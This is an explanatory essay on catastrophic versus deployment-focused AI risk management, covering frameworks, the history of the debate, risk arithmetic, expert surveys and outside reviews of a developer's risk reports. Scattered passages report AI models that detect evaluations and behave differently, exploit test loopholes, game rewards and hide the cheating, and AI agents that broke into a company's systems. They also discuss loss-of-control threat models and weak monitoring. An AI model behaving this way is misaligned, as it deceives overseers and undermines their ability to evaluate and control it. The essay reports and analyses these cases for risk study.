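# Catastrophic AI risk and the management of AI systems already in use

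## Terms and history of the two agendas

AI risk management means identifying the harms an AI system could cause, estimating their likelihood and severity, deciding how much risk to accept, reducing the rest and monitoring the result. The people who do this work fall roughly into two groups. One pursues a catastrophic-risk agenda, trying to prevent rare events of very large scale, most of which nobody has yet observed, such as an attack that kills thousands or the loss of human control over AI. The other pursues a deployment-risk agenda, addressing harm from systems already in use, such as chatbots, hiring tools and clinical software.

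A chatbot might go along with a user's plan for suicide. The company that runs the chatbot is mainly responsible for preventing this, and its staff train the model to recognise distress and point people to a crisis line. Courts become involved afterwards, when bereaved families sue. Outsiders have little information about how often this happens. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that many public databases of AI incidents (recorded events in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm) depend on voluntary reports.

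Developers address the risk that a model will help someone build a biological weapon mostly before release, by testing whether the model gives a novice real help. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with advisers from more than 30 countries, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because such tests could not rule out the danger. That year, twelve companies published or updated a frontier safety framework, which is a policy on how the developer will detect and contain the most serious risks from its most capable models.

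The same product could cause both harms. Large language models are general-purpose AI, which means one model can do many tasks, and companies build the same model into many services. Yet different teams handle the two risks, at different times and with different evidence.

Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on a very large scale, though laws and studies set different thresholds. Existential risk is the narrower risk of human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. A pandemic that killed ten million people would be a catastrophe, but not an existential one.

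### The risk-management cycle

In principle, one procedure covers both catastrophic AI risk and the management of AI systems already in use. The general template is ISO 31000, a set of guidelines from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) for organisations of any size or sector. ISO rules out its use for certification. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote a voluntary framework specifically for AI. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides the work into four functions: govern (settle who is responsible and how much risk the organisation tolerates), map (describe the context and the possible impacts), measure, and manage (set priorities, respond, keep monitoring). Both bodies are revising their texts, and a third edition of ISO 31000 has reached the committee-draft stage.

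The two agendas start from different ideas of risk. The current edition of ISO's *Risk management* (2018) defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", meaning the organisation's objectives. Read narrowly, that would let a chatbot company count a user's death chiefly as a threat to its reputation. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) combines the probability of an event with the magnitude of its consequences, including those for individuals, communities, society and the planet. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply, which gives a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths the same weight as one certain death. The two agendas disagree about whether that product means much when the probability is a guess.

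The cycle begins with scope and criteria. Managers write down what the system is for, who will use it, what misuse they can foresee and how much risk they will accept. This requires knowing their users, and a chatbot company can consult its own logs. But the team has to imagine a user who wants to build a weapon, because that person falls outside any intended use. Ziosi and colleagues found that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature and that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

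The next step is identification, the search for things that could go wrong. ISO's 2009 wording, reproduced in Fraunhofer's *Risk Identification*, allows for inputs such as historical data, theoretical analysis and expert opinion. Schuett (2022), in *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act*, uses drafts of the EU's AI law to distinguish known risks from foreseeable ones. A risk is "known" if the harm has already happened, as in the suicide case, or is certain to happen, and a company cannot plead ignorance when an incident database has a relevant entry. A risk is "foreseeable" if the harm has not happened yet but someone can already identify it, as with the weapon. Schuett's rule of thumb is that the effort a company puts into looking for foreseeable risks should grow with the possible harm, so that a developer would find it extremely difficult to claim that a catastrophe was unforeseeable.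 Past incidents are an uneven guide even to known risks, because events that drew public attention are more likely to be in the databases than those that are most frequent or most severe.

Analysis assigns each risk a likelihood and a severity, and the two cases differ at this step. NIST lists the evidence an organisation might use: expected use, past use of AI in similar contexts, public incident reports, and feedback from outsiders. Much of this evidence exists for the chatbot, at least inside the company. In an invented example, a million conversations a week touch on suicide, and reviewers reading a sample judge one answer in a thousand to be dangerous. The exposure, meaning the number of occasions on which the harm could occur, is a million a week, which gives a thousand dangerous answers a week. It is harder to estimate how many of those answers contribute to a death, but the company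 can at least tell whether the rate of dangerous answers is falling.

No such count exists for the weapon. A short record without a catastrophe also cannot rule out a rare one. If catastrophes arrived at a constant rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in T years would be e^(−λT). The chance of seeing none in three years is about 5 per cent at a rate of one a year, and about 97 per cent at a rate of one a century. Three years without a catastrophe are therefore strong evidence against the yearly rate but almost no evidence against the rate of one a century. The rate is also unlikely to stay constant while models improve.

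Analysts use substitutes, such as a method described by Ziosi and colleagues. Researchers choose a representative attack, break it into steps, estimate how each step would go without AI, use test results to judge how much AI changes that, and combine the steps into an overall estimate. They have applied the method to nine models of cyberattack risk. The tests are its weak point because they measure what a model can do rather than how likely anyone is to do it. Bengio and colleagues add that models increasingly detect when they are being tested and behave differently. The deployment side also has measurement problems, since discrimination and human rights violations are hard to estimate numerically even where there are many cases.

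The next step, evaluation, is deciding whether the estimated risk is acceptable. This requires a limit that data alone cannot determine. NIST leaves the limit to each organisation, subject to law and the norms of its sector. According to Bengio and colleagues, there is no established way to check a developer's decision to accept a risk before release.

If the risk is too high, the team treats it, for example by retraining the model, restricting who may use it, or filtering its output. The team needs evidence that these measures work, but Ziosi and colleagues call that evidence severely limited for the newest general-purpose models, because many of the measures have no sustained record in real use. The team then estimates the risk again. In Schuett's reading of the EU drafts, it repeats this process until the remaining risk is acceptable, and stops development and deployment if it cannot reduce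 the risk enough. NIST's widely used framework has a similar stopping rule, which covers both severe harms that "are actually occurring" and cases where "catastrophic risks are present", so it does not separate the two agendas in deciding when to stop.

Monitoring completes the risk management cycle. It requires information about where companies have built the model in, how people use the resulting applications, and what harm follows, but developers disclose little of this. For the chatbot, good monitoring would largely solve the data problem. For the weapon, it can detect attempts and near misses, but a manager who waits for the event itself has failed. Officials who act early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for proof may leave society exposed. Bengio and colleagues call this general problem an "evidence dilemma".

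### What "near-term" and "long-term" mix together

For years people described the two agendas as dealing with near-term and long-term issues. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, showed that these terms combine at least four distinctions: how capable the AI system must be, how far off its impacts are, how certain they are and how extreme they are. Each is a matter of degree. Writers switched between these distinctions, sometimes within a single definition. One guide to AI policy defined near-term issues by date, as those society already faces, and long-term issues mainly by capability, as those that would arise only with much more advanced AI.

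Four risks, placed on the four scales, come out like this.

| Risk | Capability needed | When the harm falls | Certainty | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot encourages a user's suicide | Today's systems suffice | Now | High: cases exist | One life at a time, across a huge number of users |
| A model helps a novice build a biological weapon | Possibly today's | Any time from now on | Low: tests measure the help, not the chance of an attack | Thousands of deaths or far more |
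| Biased decisions in hiring and credit harden into lasting inequality | Today's systems suffice | Over decades | High for the bias, low for the lasting effect | Large, spread across a society |
| People lose control of an AI system that outstrips them | Well beyond today's | Unknown | Low | Up to extinction |

The suicide case is near-term by almost any definition, and loss of control is the standard long-term example. The other two cases fit neither label. The weapon may require no better model than those already on sale, so it is near-term in capability and possibly in time, but it is as uncertain and extreme as any risk on the long-term list. Hardened inequality comes from ordinary present-day systems, but its consequences may outlast everyone who built them. Prunkl and Whittlestone worried that such long-run effects of current AI would be overlooked because neither camp claimed them.

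They also thought that how certain and how extreme AI's impacts are explains people's motives better than when those impacts would occur. Some researchers want to work where the stakes are highest and accept that this involves speculation. Others prefer more concrete problems; the computer scientist Andrew Ng compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Confusing these scales led people to argue past each other. Oren Etzioni, another computer scientist, cited a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon to rebut the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had argued that such AI could threaten humanity's existence. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell answered that Bostrom's argument had never assumed superhuman AI was imminent. Moral views also matter, such as whether people alive today have a stronger claim than people not yet born, or whether help should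 go first to the worst off.

"Catastrophic risk" and "deployment risk" are better labels, though they overlap. "Catastrophic" refers to the size of the harm, and "deployment" to whether the system is in use. A large cyberattack carried out with a released model would fall under both. Bengio and colleagues report growing evidence that attackers already use AI in real operations.

### How the communities separated, 2016 to 2024

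In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) trace the habit of defining AI safety by future catastrophe back to the first uses of the phrase. In 2014 Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* introduced a wide public to the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe. Research on algorithmic bias reached a large public in May 2016, when reporters at ProPublica published an analysis of software that American courts used to score defendants' risk of reoffending. Among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, the software had marked Black people as high-risk almost twice as often as white people. That same year the researcher Kate Crawford, writing in the *New York Times*, called existential worries "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today".

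*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues, gave the other side a technical programme. It set out five problems that researchers could study on existing machine-learning systems, including systems that game their own reward and systems that fail when conditions change. The paper supported work on fairness and privacy, but treated "accidents" as a separate class of problem, defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that arises from a badly chosen objective or careless training. This boundary was odd, because a hiring model that learns to mark down women against its designers' wishes is an accident by that definition. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) later matched three of the problems to real-world cases and looked for what the original scheme had missed. By then, accidents and fairness had become established as separate areas of work.

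"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", published in 2021 by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, argued that ever larger language models use a great deal of energy, absorb prejudice from undocumented text, and produce fluent prose that readers mistake for understanding. Google had objected to the paper before publication, and Gebru left the company in the dispute (she said Google fired her, Google said she resigned). Her departure turned an academic argument into a quarrel about who may criticise the firms that build AI. The dispute hardened the divide because it located the danger in what the companies were already doing. In the same year, a widely read paper that Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote defined safety research in machine learning with an emphasis on "long-term and long-tail risks".

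The two camps split openly in 2023. In March an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models and cited "Stochastic Parrots" in support. The paper's authors rejected the letter, replying that AI was already causing harm and that the harm came from people and corporations. In May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, along with prominent academics. Heads of government were now discussing the risk of extinction, and critics could point out that some of the people warning about AI were also selling it.

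That November the British government held the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park. The governments' declaration stressed "particular safety risks" at the frontier of AI, namely misuse, loss of control and cybersecurity, and recognised human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy as broader impacts. The text covered both agendas, but the summit's name and most of its follow-up concerned catastrophic risk. More than a hundred trade unions, campaign groups and experts had complained beforehand that the meeting excluded the people AI already affected. The summit also led to the *International AI Safety Report*. Its 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, but for 2026 Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope to frontier risks and left those subjects to other bodies, including a United Nations panel.

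At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks for severe risks and to name the risk thresholds they would not cross. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) dates the frontier safety framework as an institution from that meeting. Companies now had a standard document for catastrophic risk and staff to write it, but they promised no comparable plan for the harms their released products were already causing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that the frameworks concentrate on preset categories such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and that only Meta had committed to looking for new kinds of risk after release.

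## The case for putting catastrophic risk first

People who want to put catastrophic risk first argue that the harm could be very large and impossible to undo. A company can withdraw a hiring model that marks down women and compensate the applicants, but nobody can recall an engineered virus once it is spreading. Because the worst cases may leave no chance for correction, proponents want developers and governments to work on them in advance, even if the evidence is thin and other harms are already visible.

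### Scale, irreversibility and the first failure

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) set out the argument early and in full. It came from the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit behind that year's one-sentence statement on extinction. The paper traces catastrophe to four sources: people who deliberately use AI to cause mass harm, competition that pushes companies and armies to deploy unsafe systems, accidents inside the organisations that build AI, and AI systems that escape human control.

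Biological weapons were their clearest example of how AI could multiply a risk. They cited an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and equipment to create new pathogens, and assumed that the chance of an engineered pandemic is proportional to that number. By this reasoning, if AI assistants gave a hundred times as many people the same skills, the risk would also be a hundred times higher.

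That is true only if the newcomers are as likely to attempt an attack as the existing specialists, and if lack of skill is what holds attackers back. As an example of the motive, Hendrycks and colleagues cited Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult whose members released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995 in the hope of bringing about the end of the world. They killed 13 people and injured 5,800. The attack fell far short of its aim, which is consistent with lack of skill being the limit, but one case is little evidence of how many such groups exist.

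A biological attack is hard to reverse because pathogens can spread quickly. A hundred days after scientists detected and sequenced the omicron variant of the coronavirus, it had infected a quarter of the United States and half of Europe. A single careless group can also expose everyone to the danger. If nine of ten laboratories withhold a model with dangerous biological skills but the tenth publishes it, anyone can use it and nobody can take it back.

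Engineers made aircraft safer partly by studying crashes. Hendrycks and colleagues thought that this method fails for the largest risks, and gave an example from the Cuban Missile Crisis. In October 1962 the crew of a Soviet submarine, out of radio contact while American warships dropped depth charges nearby, did not know whether a war had begun. The captain and the political officer agreed to launch a nuclear torpedo. On any other Soviet submarine in those waters their consent would have been enough, but the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, happened to be aboard and talked the captain out of it. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that nuclear war had been avoided more by luck than by wisdom, and that people should not rely on luck in the same way with AI. They conceded that the AI of 2023 could not yet contribute to every risk on their list, but they wanted to start preparing anyway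 because waiting for more advanced systems might leave it too late.

The claim that there is no second chance is strongest for extinction. A pandemic that killed ten million people would leave survivors with strong reason to tighten the rules. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, therefore ask for a separate argument for any prediction of extinction. In their scheme, a hazard causes extinction only if it produces real effects, spreads widely, outpaces attempts to stop it, becomes a catastrophe for civilisation and then prevents recovery. Each step needs its own evidence, and proof that AI could cause severe disruption supports only the early steps. Human populations are scattered and can adapt, so even an unprecedented disaster would not necessarily kill everyone. They also describe a slower route with no single disaster, in which people hand decisions to AI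 systems until they can no longer realistically take them back. They give no probability for either route.

Prominent optimists and pessimists also disagree about whether people could recover from a failure. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract the chains of reasoning from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. It found 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 of them pessimistic and 87 optimistic. Two of the speakers it compared, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, agree about what AI can do now and both regard extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to develop gradually and countermeasures to keep up, as spam filters did. Yampolskiy holds that people can fix a mistake in cybersecurity but not one with an existential risk. Their dispute is mostly about forecasts and causes, so evidence could in principle narrow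 it, but the clearest evidence would be a failure, which Yampolskiy thinks would be irreversible.

### Capabilities that outpace the evidence

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which AI capabilities advance faster than evidence about their risks. In February 2026 they reported that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that would take a programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. Researchers studying the risks have to design a study, recruit people and analyse the results, and by then the developer may have replaced the model they studied. Pre-release tests have also become less reliable, partly because models exploit loopholes in them, so they could miss a dangerous capability.

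The mismatch has since grown. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November by METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced models, also describes those capabilities in its full title as "getting harder to measure". METR also studied how far AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. Its central estimate, as relayed by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research, a loop that could leave evaluators even less time.

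Sienicki and Sienicki write the worry as a difference:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

Here C_AI represents the AI capabilities that matter, and C_control represents the ability of developers, governments and others to understand, limit and interrupt AI systems. The gap G widens whenever C_AI grows faster than C_control. Neither quantity has an agreed unit, so nobody can compute G. A widening gap would not prove danger, because safeguards may still be more than sufficient, and a constant gap may already be too wide.

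The dilemma does not by itself favour early action, and Bengio and colleagues recommend no policy. Those who put catastrophe first also judge that a needless safeguard wastes money and time only until someone removes it, whereas a missing one could lead to irreversible harm. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gave examples of how safeguards had hurt the company's business in a reply to a critic, which thezvi reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. He wrote that Anthropic's filters against biological misuse block so many harmless requests that biologists joke about them, and that competitors use this in their sales pitches. Anthropic also kept its Mythos-class models from general release between February and June 2026 while it strengthened safeguards against cyberattacks, and Amodei thinks the company lost much of its lead of several months as a result. Both measures were reversible, but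 laws are harder to undo.

Some people who put catastrophic risk first now want to slow AI development. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. Christiano co-invented one of the main techniques for training chatbots and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but was expressing a personal view in these lectures. Christiano describes how training methods that reward high scores produce models that increasingly cheat to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, some models learn to hide it better. Christiano also thinks that the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, by AI agents that OpenAI was testing, followed much of the course a takeover attempt would. Christiano recommends slowing down now, until there is enough security and oversight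 to slow down more sharply later.

In September, CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reported a similar warning from a researcher at another leading developer, after a colleague had resigned over such concerns. Christiano and the researcher both know the technology well, but their figures are personal judgements. Christiano's figure also applies only if nobody takes much extra care, so it is not a forecast of what will happen.

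### An expected-loss calculation

The argument from scale can be put as arithmetic. The numbers here are invented for illustration. One AI harm kills 5,000 people every year. Another has an annual probability p of killing 10 million people at once, and otherwise kills nobody. Its expected toll is p × 10,000,000 deaths a year. The two are equal when

p = 5,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 0.0005, or 0.05 per cent,

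which is one chance in 2,000 each year. Above that the rare harm has the larger expected toll, and below it the common one does.

The problem is that the answer depends heavily on p. If informed people can say only that p is between 0.001 and 1 per cent, the expected toll is between 100 and 100,000 deaths a year, which ranges from a fiftieth of the ordinary harm to twenty times as much.

Where money does the most good also depends on tractability, meaning how much of the harm a given effort would remove, and not only on the size of the problem. Suppose a fixed budget would prevent a fifth of the ordinary deaths, saving 1,000 people a year. The table gives the expected number of lives saved if the same budget instead lowered the probability of the catastrophe by a hundredth or a tenth of its value.

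| Annual probability of the catastrophe | Expected deaths a year | Saved if the probability falls by a hundredth | Saved if it falls by a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 100 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.05% | 5,000 | 50 | 500 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 100,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

At a probability of 0.1 per cent the catastrophe has twice the expected toll of the ordinary harm. Yet if the budget can shave off only a hundredth of it, the money saves ten times as many people when it goes to the ordinary harm. If the budget can remove a tenth, the two uses tie. In general the catastrophe is the better use of the money when

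p > 0.05% × (share of ordinary deaths prevented ÷ share of the catastrophe's probability removed).

Someone who thinks catastrophic risk is larger than the risk from AI systems already in use still has to show that something useful can be done about it. Some spending helps with both, such as money for hospitals and other forms of resilience (society's capacity to withstand harm whatever its source), and a comparison that credits this spending to only one of them understates its value.

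The method works less well for extinction. With eight billion deaths instead of ten million, the break-even probability drops to about one in 1.6 million a year, even without counting people not yet born. No test or survey can distinguish a probability of one in a million from one in ten million. At that point almost any story about extinction outweighs almost any present harm, a problem philosophers call "Pascal's mugging". The calculation is more useful for catastrophes of bounded size, and the case for extinction risk has to rest on evidence about each step that would lead to extinction.

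### Ordinary harms and existing institutions

The case also rests on the premise that ordinary harms attract a response even if nobody planned for them. Victims complain, sue, vote and switch to competitors. Companies pay damages, regulators see a pattern and insurers raise their prices. None of these responses works well for a catastrophe. A developer whose product helped to kill ten million people could pay for only a small fraction of the damage, so the threat of a lawsuit deters it far less than the size of the harm would justify. On this view, planners should put their scarce effort into risks where the usual feedback is missing.

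This premise makes a large difference over time. In the invented example, at the probability where the two harms tie, 5,000 deaths a year would come to 100,000 in twenty years if nothing changed, about the same as the catastrophe's expected toll over that period. If lawsuits and repairs cut the annual toll by a fifth each year, to 4,000, then 3,200 and so on, the total would never exceed 25,000. The catastrophe's probability has no such reason to fall, because no one is learning from past cases.

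The premise that institutions reduce ordinary AI harms in this way looks doubtful. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, note that other dangerous industries rely on mandatory standards, enforcement and liability to protect people who cannot protect themselves. For AI, they call such mechanisms "nascent or absent". Hendrycks and colleagues wanted the law to hold developers liable for the damage their systems cause, which suggests that courts were not already doing so. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that frequent harms leave a record people could learn from, whether or not anyone is learning from it yet.

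### What 272 experts estimated

Saeri and colleagues set out to compare AI risks, which earlier surveys had rarely done. They recruited 272 AI risk specialists from 37 countries for a Delphi study, in which the same people answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds. Between rounds, participants see how others answered and why, and may revise their answers. The rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all three.

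The list had 24 risks, from discrimination and loss of privacy to AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. Participants rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause over the next five years. The "substantial" level covered 1 to 99 casualties or losses of up to $100 million, and "severe" went up to a million deaths or $10 billion. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation, such as a global collapse of democracy. A harm that killed 5,000 people a year would cause 25,000 deaths over the five years and count as severe.

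Participants answered once for business as usual, with no further measures against AI risk, and once for a world in which governments and organisations make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". Under business as usual, they gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. The five risks below had the highest average severity.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic efforts |
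|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% | Below 10% |

Five risks stayed above 10 per cent even with mitigations: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, environmental harm (12 per cent), and inequality and unemployment (11 per cent). None of the 24 risks fell below 5 per cent. One participant wrote of dangerous capabilities that "even with safety measures in place, the potential for catastrophic misuse remains".

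These answers support concern about catastrophe, but they include risks outside the short list of weapons and cyberattacks in most frontier safety frameworks. False information, environmental harm and inequality come largely from AI in everyday use. Misaligned AI, the standard example of a catastrophic risk, dropped to 9 per cent with mitigations, a little below inequality and unemployment. The difference is too small to mean much, but participants evidently did not think catastrophe could come only from laboratories and terrorists.

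The fall between the two scenarios was largest for some of the gravest risks, but Saeri and colleagues warn that it may not measure tractability. Participants may have thought that work on those risks was already under way, or the high numbers may have had further to fall. The researchers did not ask participants which measures would work or what they would cost, so the study provides no data for the last two columns of the invented table above.

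The percentages should be read cautiously because they average the personal beliefs of people who chose to answer a survey about AI risk and rated the subjects they work on. Studies of forecasting have found that specialists often give extreme events much higher odds than people with a record of accurate predictions do. Participants also disagreed most about the catastrophic end of the scale. The percentages cannot be combined into an overall probability of catastrophe either. If 18 risks of 10 per cent each were independent, there would be an 85 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030, but Saeri and colleagues reject this reading because they never asked about the joint probability and the risks probably share causes.

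The threshold was also low. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage in 2005, so an AI-related loss of that size would count as catastrophic without resembling what Hendrycks and colleagues feared. The researchers first set the threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot because some of the risks already cost more than that every year. Forecasting tournaments that asked about catastrophes with 800 million deaths put the probability by 2030 at 0.01 to 0.35 per cent. The difference in definition may explain much of the gap between those figures and the Delphi results, and the difference in respondents may explain some of it, but nobody can say how much each contributes.

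Even the low forecasts do not refute the argument. A 0.01 per cent chance of 800 million deaths is an expected toll of 80,000, or 8,000 a year over ten years, which is more than the hypothetical figure for ordinary harm. At 0.35 per cent, the expected toll is 280,000 a year. But no forecaster has a track record on events this rare, and if the true probability were a tenth of the lowest forecast, the expected toll would fall to 800 a year.

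### Whether the probabilities are only guesses

Critics object that multiplying a guess by a very large number produces another guess. Some people who disagree with these critics still grant much of this. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls the science of loss-of-control risk "nascent" and says there is no settled way to measure whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish results on alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend, but training may only have taught the models to game those tests. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, finds it hard to put a confident upper limit on the risk even a few months ahead.

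One reply is that everyone has to guess the probability. A government that spends nothing on the invented catastrophe because its probability is unknown acts as though the probability were below the break-even point. This is true, and it shows that both sides need a number, but it doesn't help them choose one.

Another reply is that even a small chance that the pessimists are right can greatly raise the expected toll. Suppose an official is 90 per cent confident that the annual probability of a catastrophe is a negligible 0.001 per cent, but allows a 10 per cent chance that the pessimists are right and it is 1 per cent. The average is (0.9 × 0.001) + (0.1 × 1), or about 0.1 per cent. That gives an expected toll of roughly 10,000 deaths a year, twice that of the ordinary harm, even though the official thinks the danger is almost certainly tiny. Doubt about a probability is therefore no reason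 to treat it as zero. But the official still has to guess how likely the pessimists are to be right, and the result depends heavily on that guess. If the official lowered it from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, the expected toll would drop to about 1,100 and the ordinary harm would come first again.

A better answer is to rely less on the final number and more on intermediate questions that people can test, such as whether a model can carry out a long attack unaided, whether monitoring would catch the attack, and how quickly staff could shut the model down. A developer can use this evidence to argue that its models are safe, and outsiders can check the argument for weak steps.

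### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) presents arguments of this kind, including eight claims about misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue aims their developers did not intend. Among them are that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that undetected severe misalignment throughout a model is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from several other kinds of misalignment. Anthropic assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately, as the argument from irreversibility would suggest. It rated the overall risk "low", up from "very low" in the previous report, as the blog ai.rud.is notes in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automatic filters that screen for misuse.

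In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in October that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July. They attributed this mainly to the limits of what the models could do, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have revealed a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions.

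Both sides can draw on this finding. People who would rather fund work on present harms can point out that an outside evaluator with access to unpublished material saw little immediate danger of catastrophe. But if a model is safe because it is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, that reason no longer holds once the model can, and METR itself estimates that the pace of improvement has roughly doubled.

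METR's reviews of a related danger, that AI could automate research and so make progress too fast to control, follow the same pattern. In May, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models was very low, but it found Anthropic's own evidence inadequate. That evidence included a small survey of how staff used the model, in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed because other evidence indicated that Opus 4.6 could not automate research in the fields that mattered.

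By November the reviewers were less sure about newer models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Cotra, whom thezvi quotes, personally thought Anthropic had probably crossed its threshold for a dramatic acceleration of research. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks that might slow the process, so outsiders cannot check how long limited capabilities will keep the risk low.

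## The case for putting harms from deployed systems first

People can put the harms of AI systems already in use first and still believe that a catastrophe would be terrible. Some think that those suffering now have a stronger claim to help. Others doubt that anyone can manage an unmeasurable risk, or suspect that warnings of catastrophe mainly serve the companies that issue them. Critics often make these moral, epistemic and political arguments together, but each depends on different evidence, so a weakness in one does not refute the others.

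### The moral argument

Gebru, Bender and their "Stochastic Parrots" co-authors made all three arguments when they rejected the pause letter in March 2023, in a statement published by Gebru's research institute (DAIR, 2023). Their moral case began with particular people: immigrants facing "digital border walls", workers traumatised by filtering the output of AI systems, artists whose work companies had taken, and gig workers struggling to pay their bills. They wanted these people to have a say in decisions about AI. They also wanted the law to make companies disclose their training data and model designs and take responsibility for their products' output. That September, Bender (2023) extended the argument to everyday uses in *ChatGP-why*, asking when, if ever, synthetic text is safe, appropriate and desirable.

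Knowing who the victims are is a poor reason to put them first. Someone who would die in an engineered pandemic in 2030 is very probably alive today, and differs from the traumatised worker only in that nobody can identify them yet. The statement also attacked longtermism, which gives great weight to people who may live in the far future, but an official can fear an attack within five years without caring about the far future. Concern for the powerless does not clearly favour present harms either, because the countries with the fewest hospital beds would probably suffer most in a pandemic.

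The argument is much stronger when it concerns responsibility. A company that exposes its workers to traumatic material wrongs them now, and paying for research on bioweapon risks doesn't make up for that, just as donating to flood defences doesn't entitle a factory owner to keep poisoning a river. Developers and the businesses that use their models therefore have a duty to stop the harm they cause, however large the other risks are. The argument is less useful to a government or charity that caused neither harm and has to divide a budget between them.

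### The epistemic argument

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, sorts AI risks by the evidence for them. The observable ones include job losses, bias and the concentration of computing power in a few firms. The speculative ones include misaligned superintelligence and runaway self-improvement, and El Louadi thinks nobody can design rules for a machine that does not exist. The two groups are not cleanly separated, because El Louadi's evidence of current job losses is a forecast that more than 300 million jobs are "at risk".

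In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a widely read essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor define speculative risk more carefully. They call a risk speculative if it may turn out to be zero and research could settle the matter, and they put catastrophic misalignment in this class. Another example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Further measurements could determine whether it was on course to hit, and they did. The risk of a nuclear war in the next ten years is not speculative in this sense, because it depends on decisions that nobody has made yet.

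That is no reason to ignore the risk. Astronomers kept measuring YR4 because they did not know whether it would hit. The classification is also open to doubt, since the outcome depends partly on what companies build and how millions of people use it, which looks more like the war. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to the numbers is stronger. Insurers estimate the risk of car accidents from past records, and poker players work out their odds from the rules of the game. Forecasters of an AI catastrophe have neither, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor want officials to stop multiplying such estimates and choose policies that help, or at least do no damage, whichever view of AI proves right.

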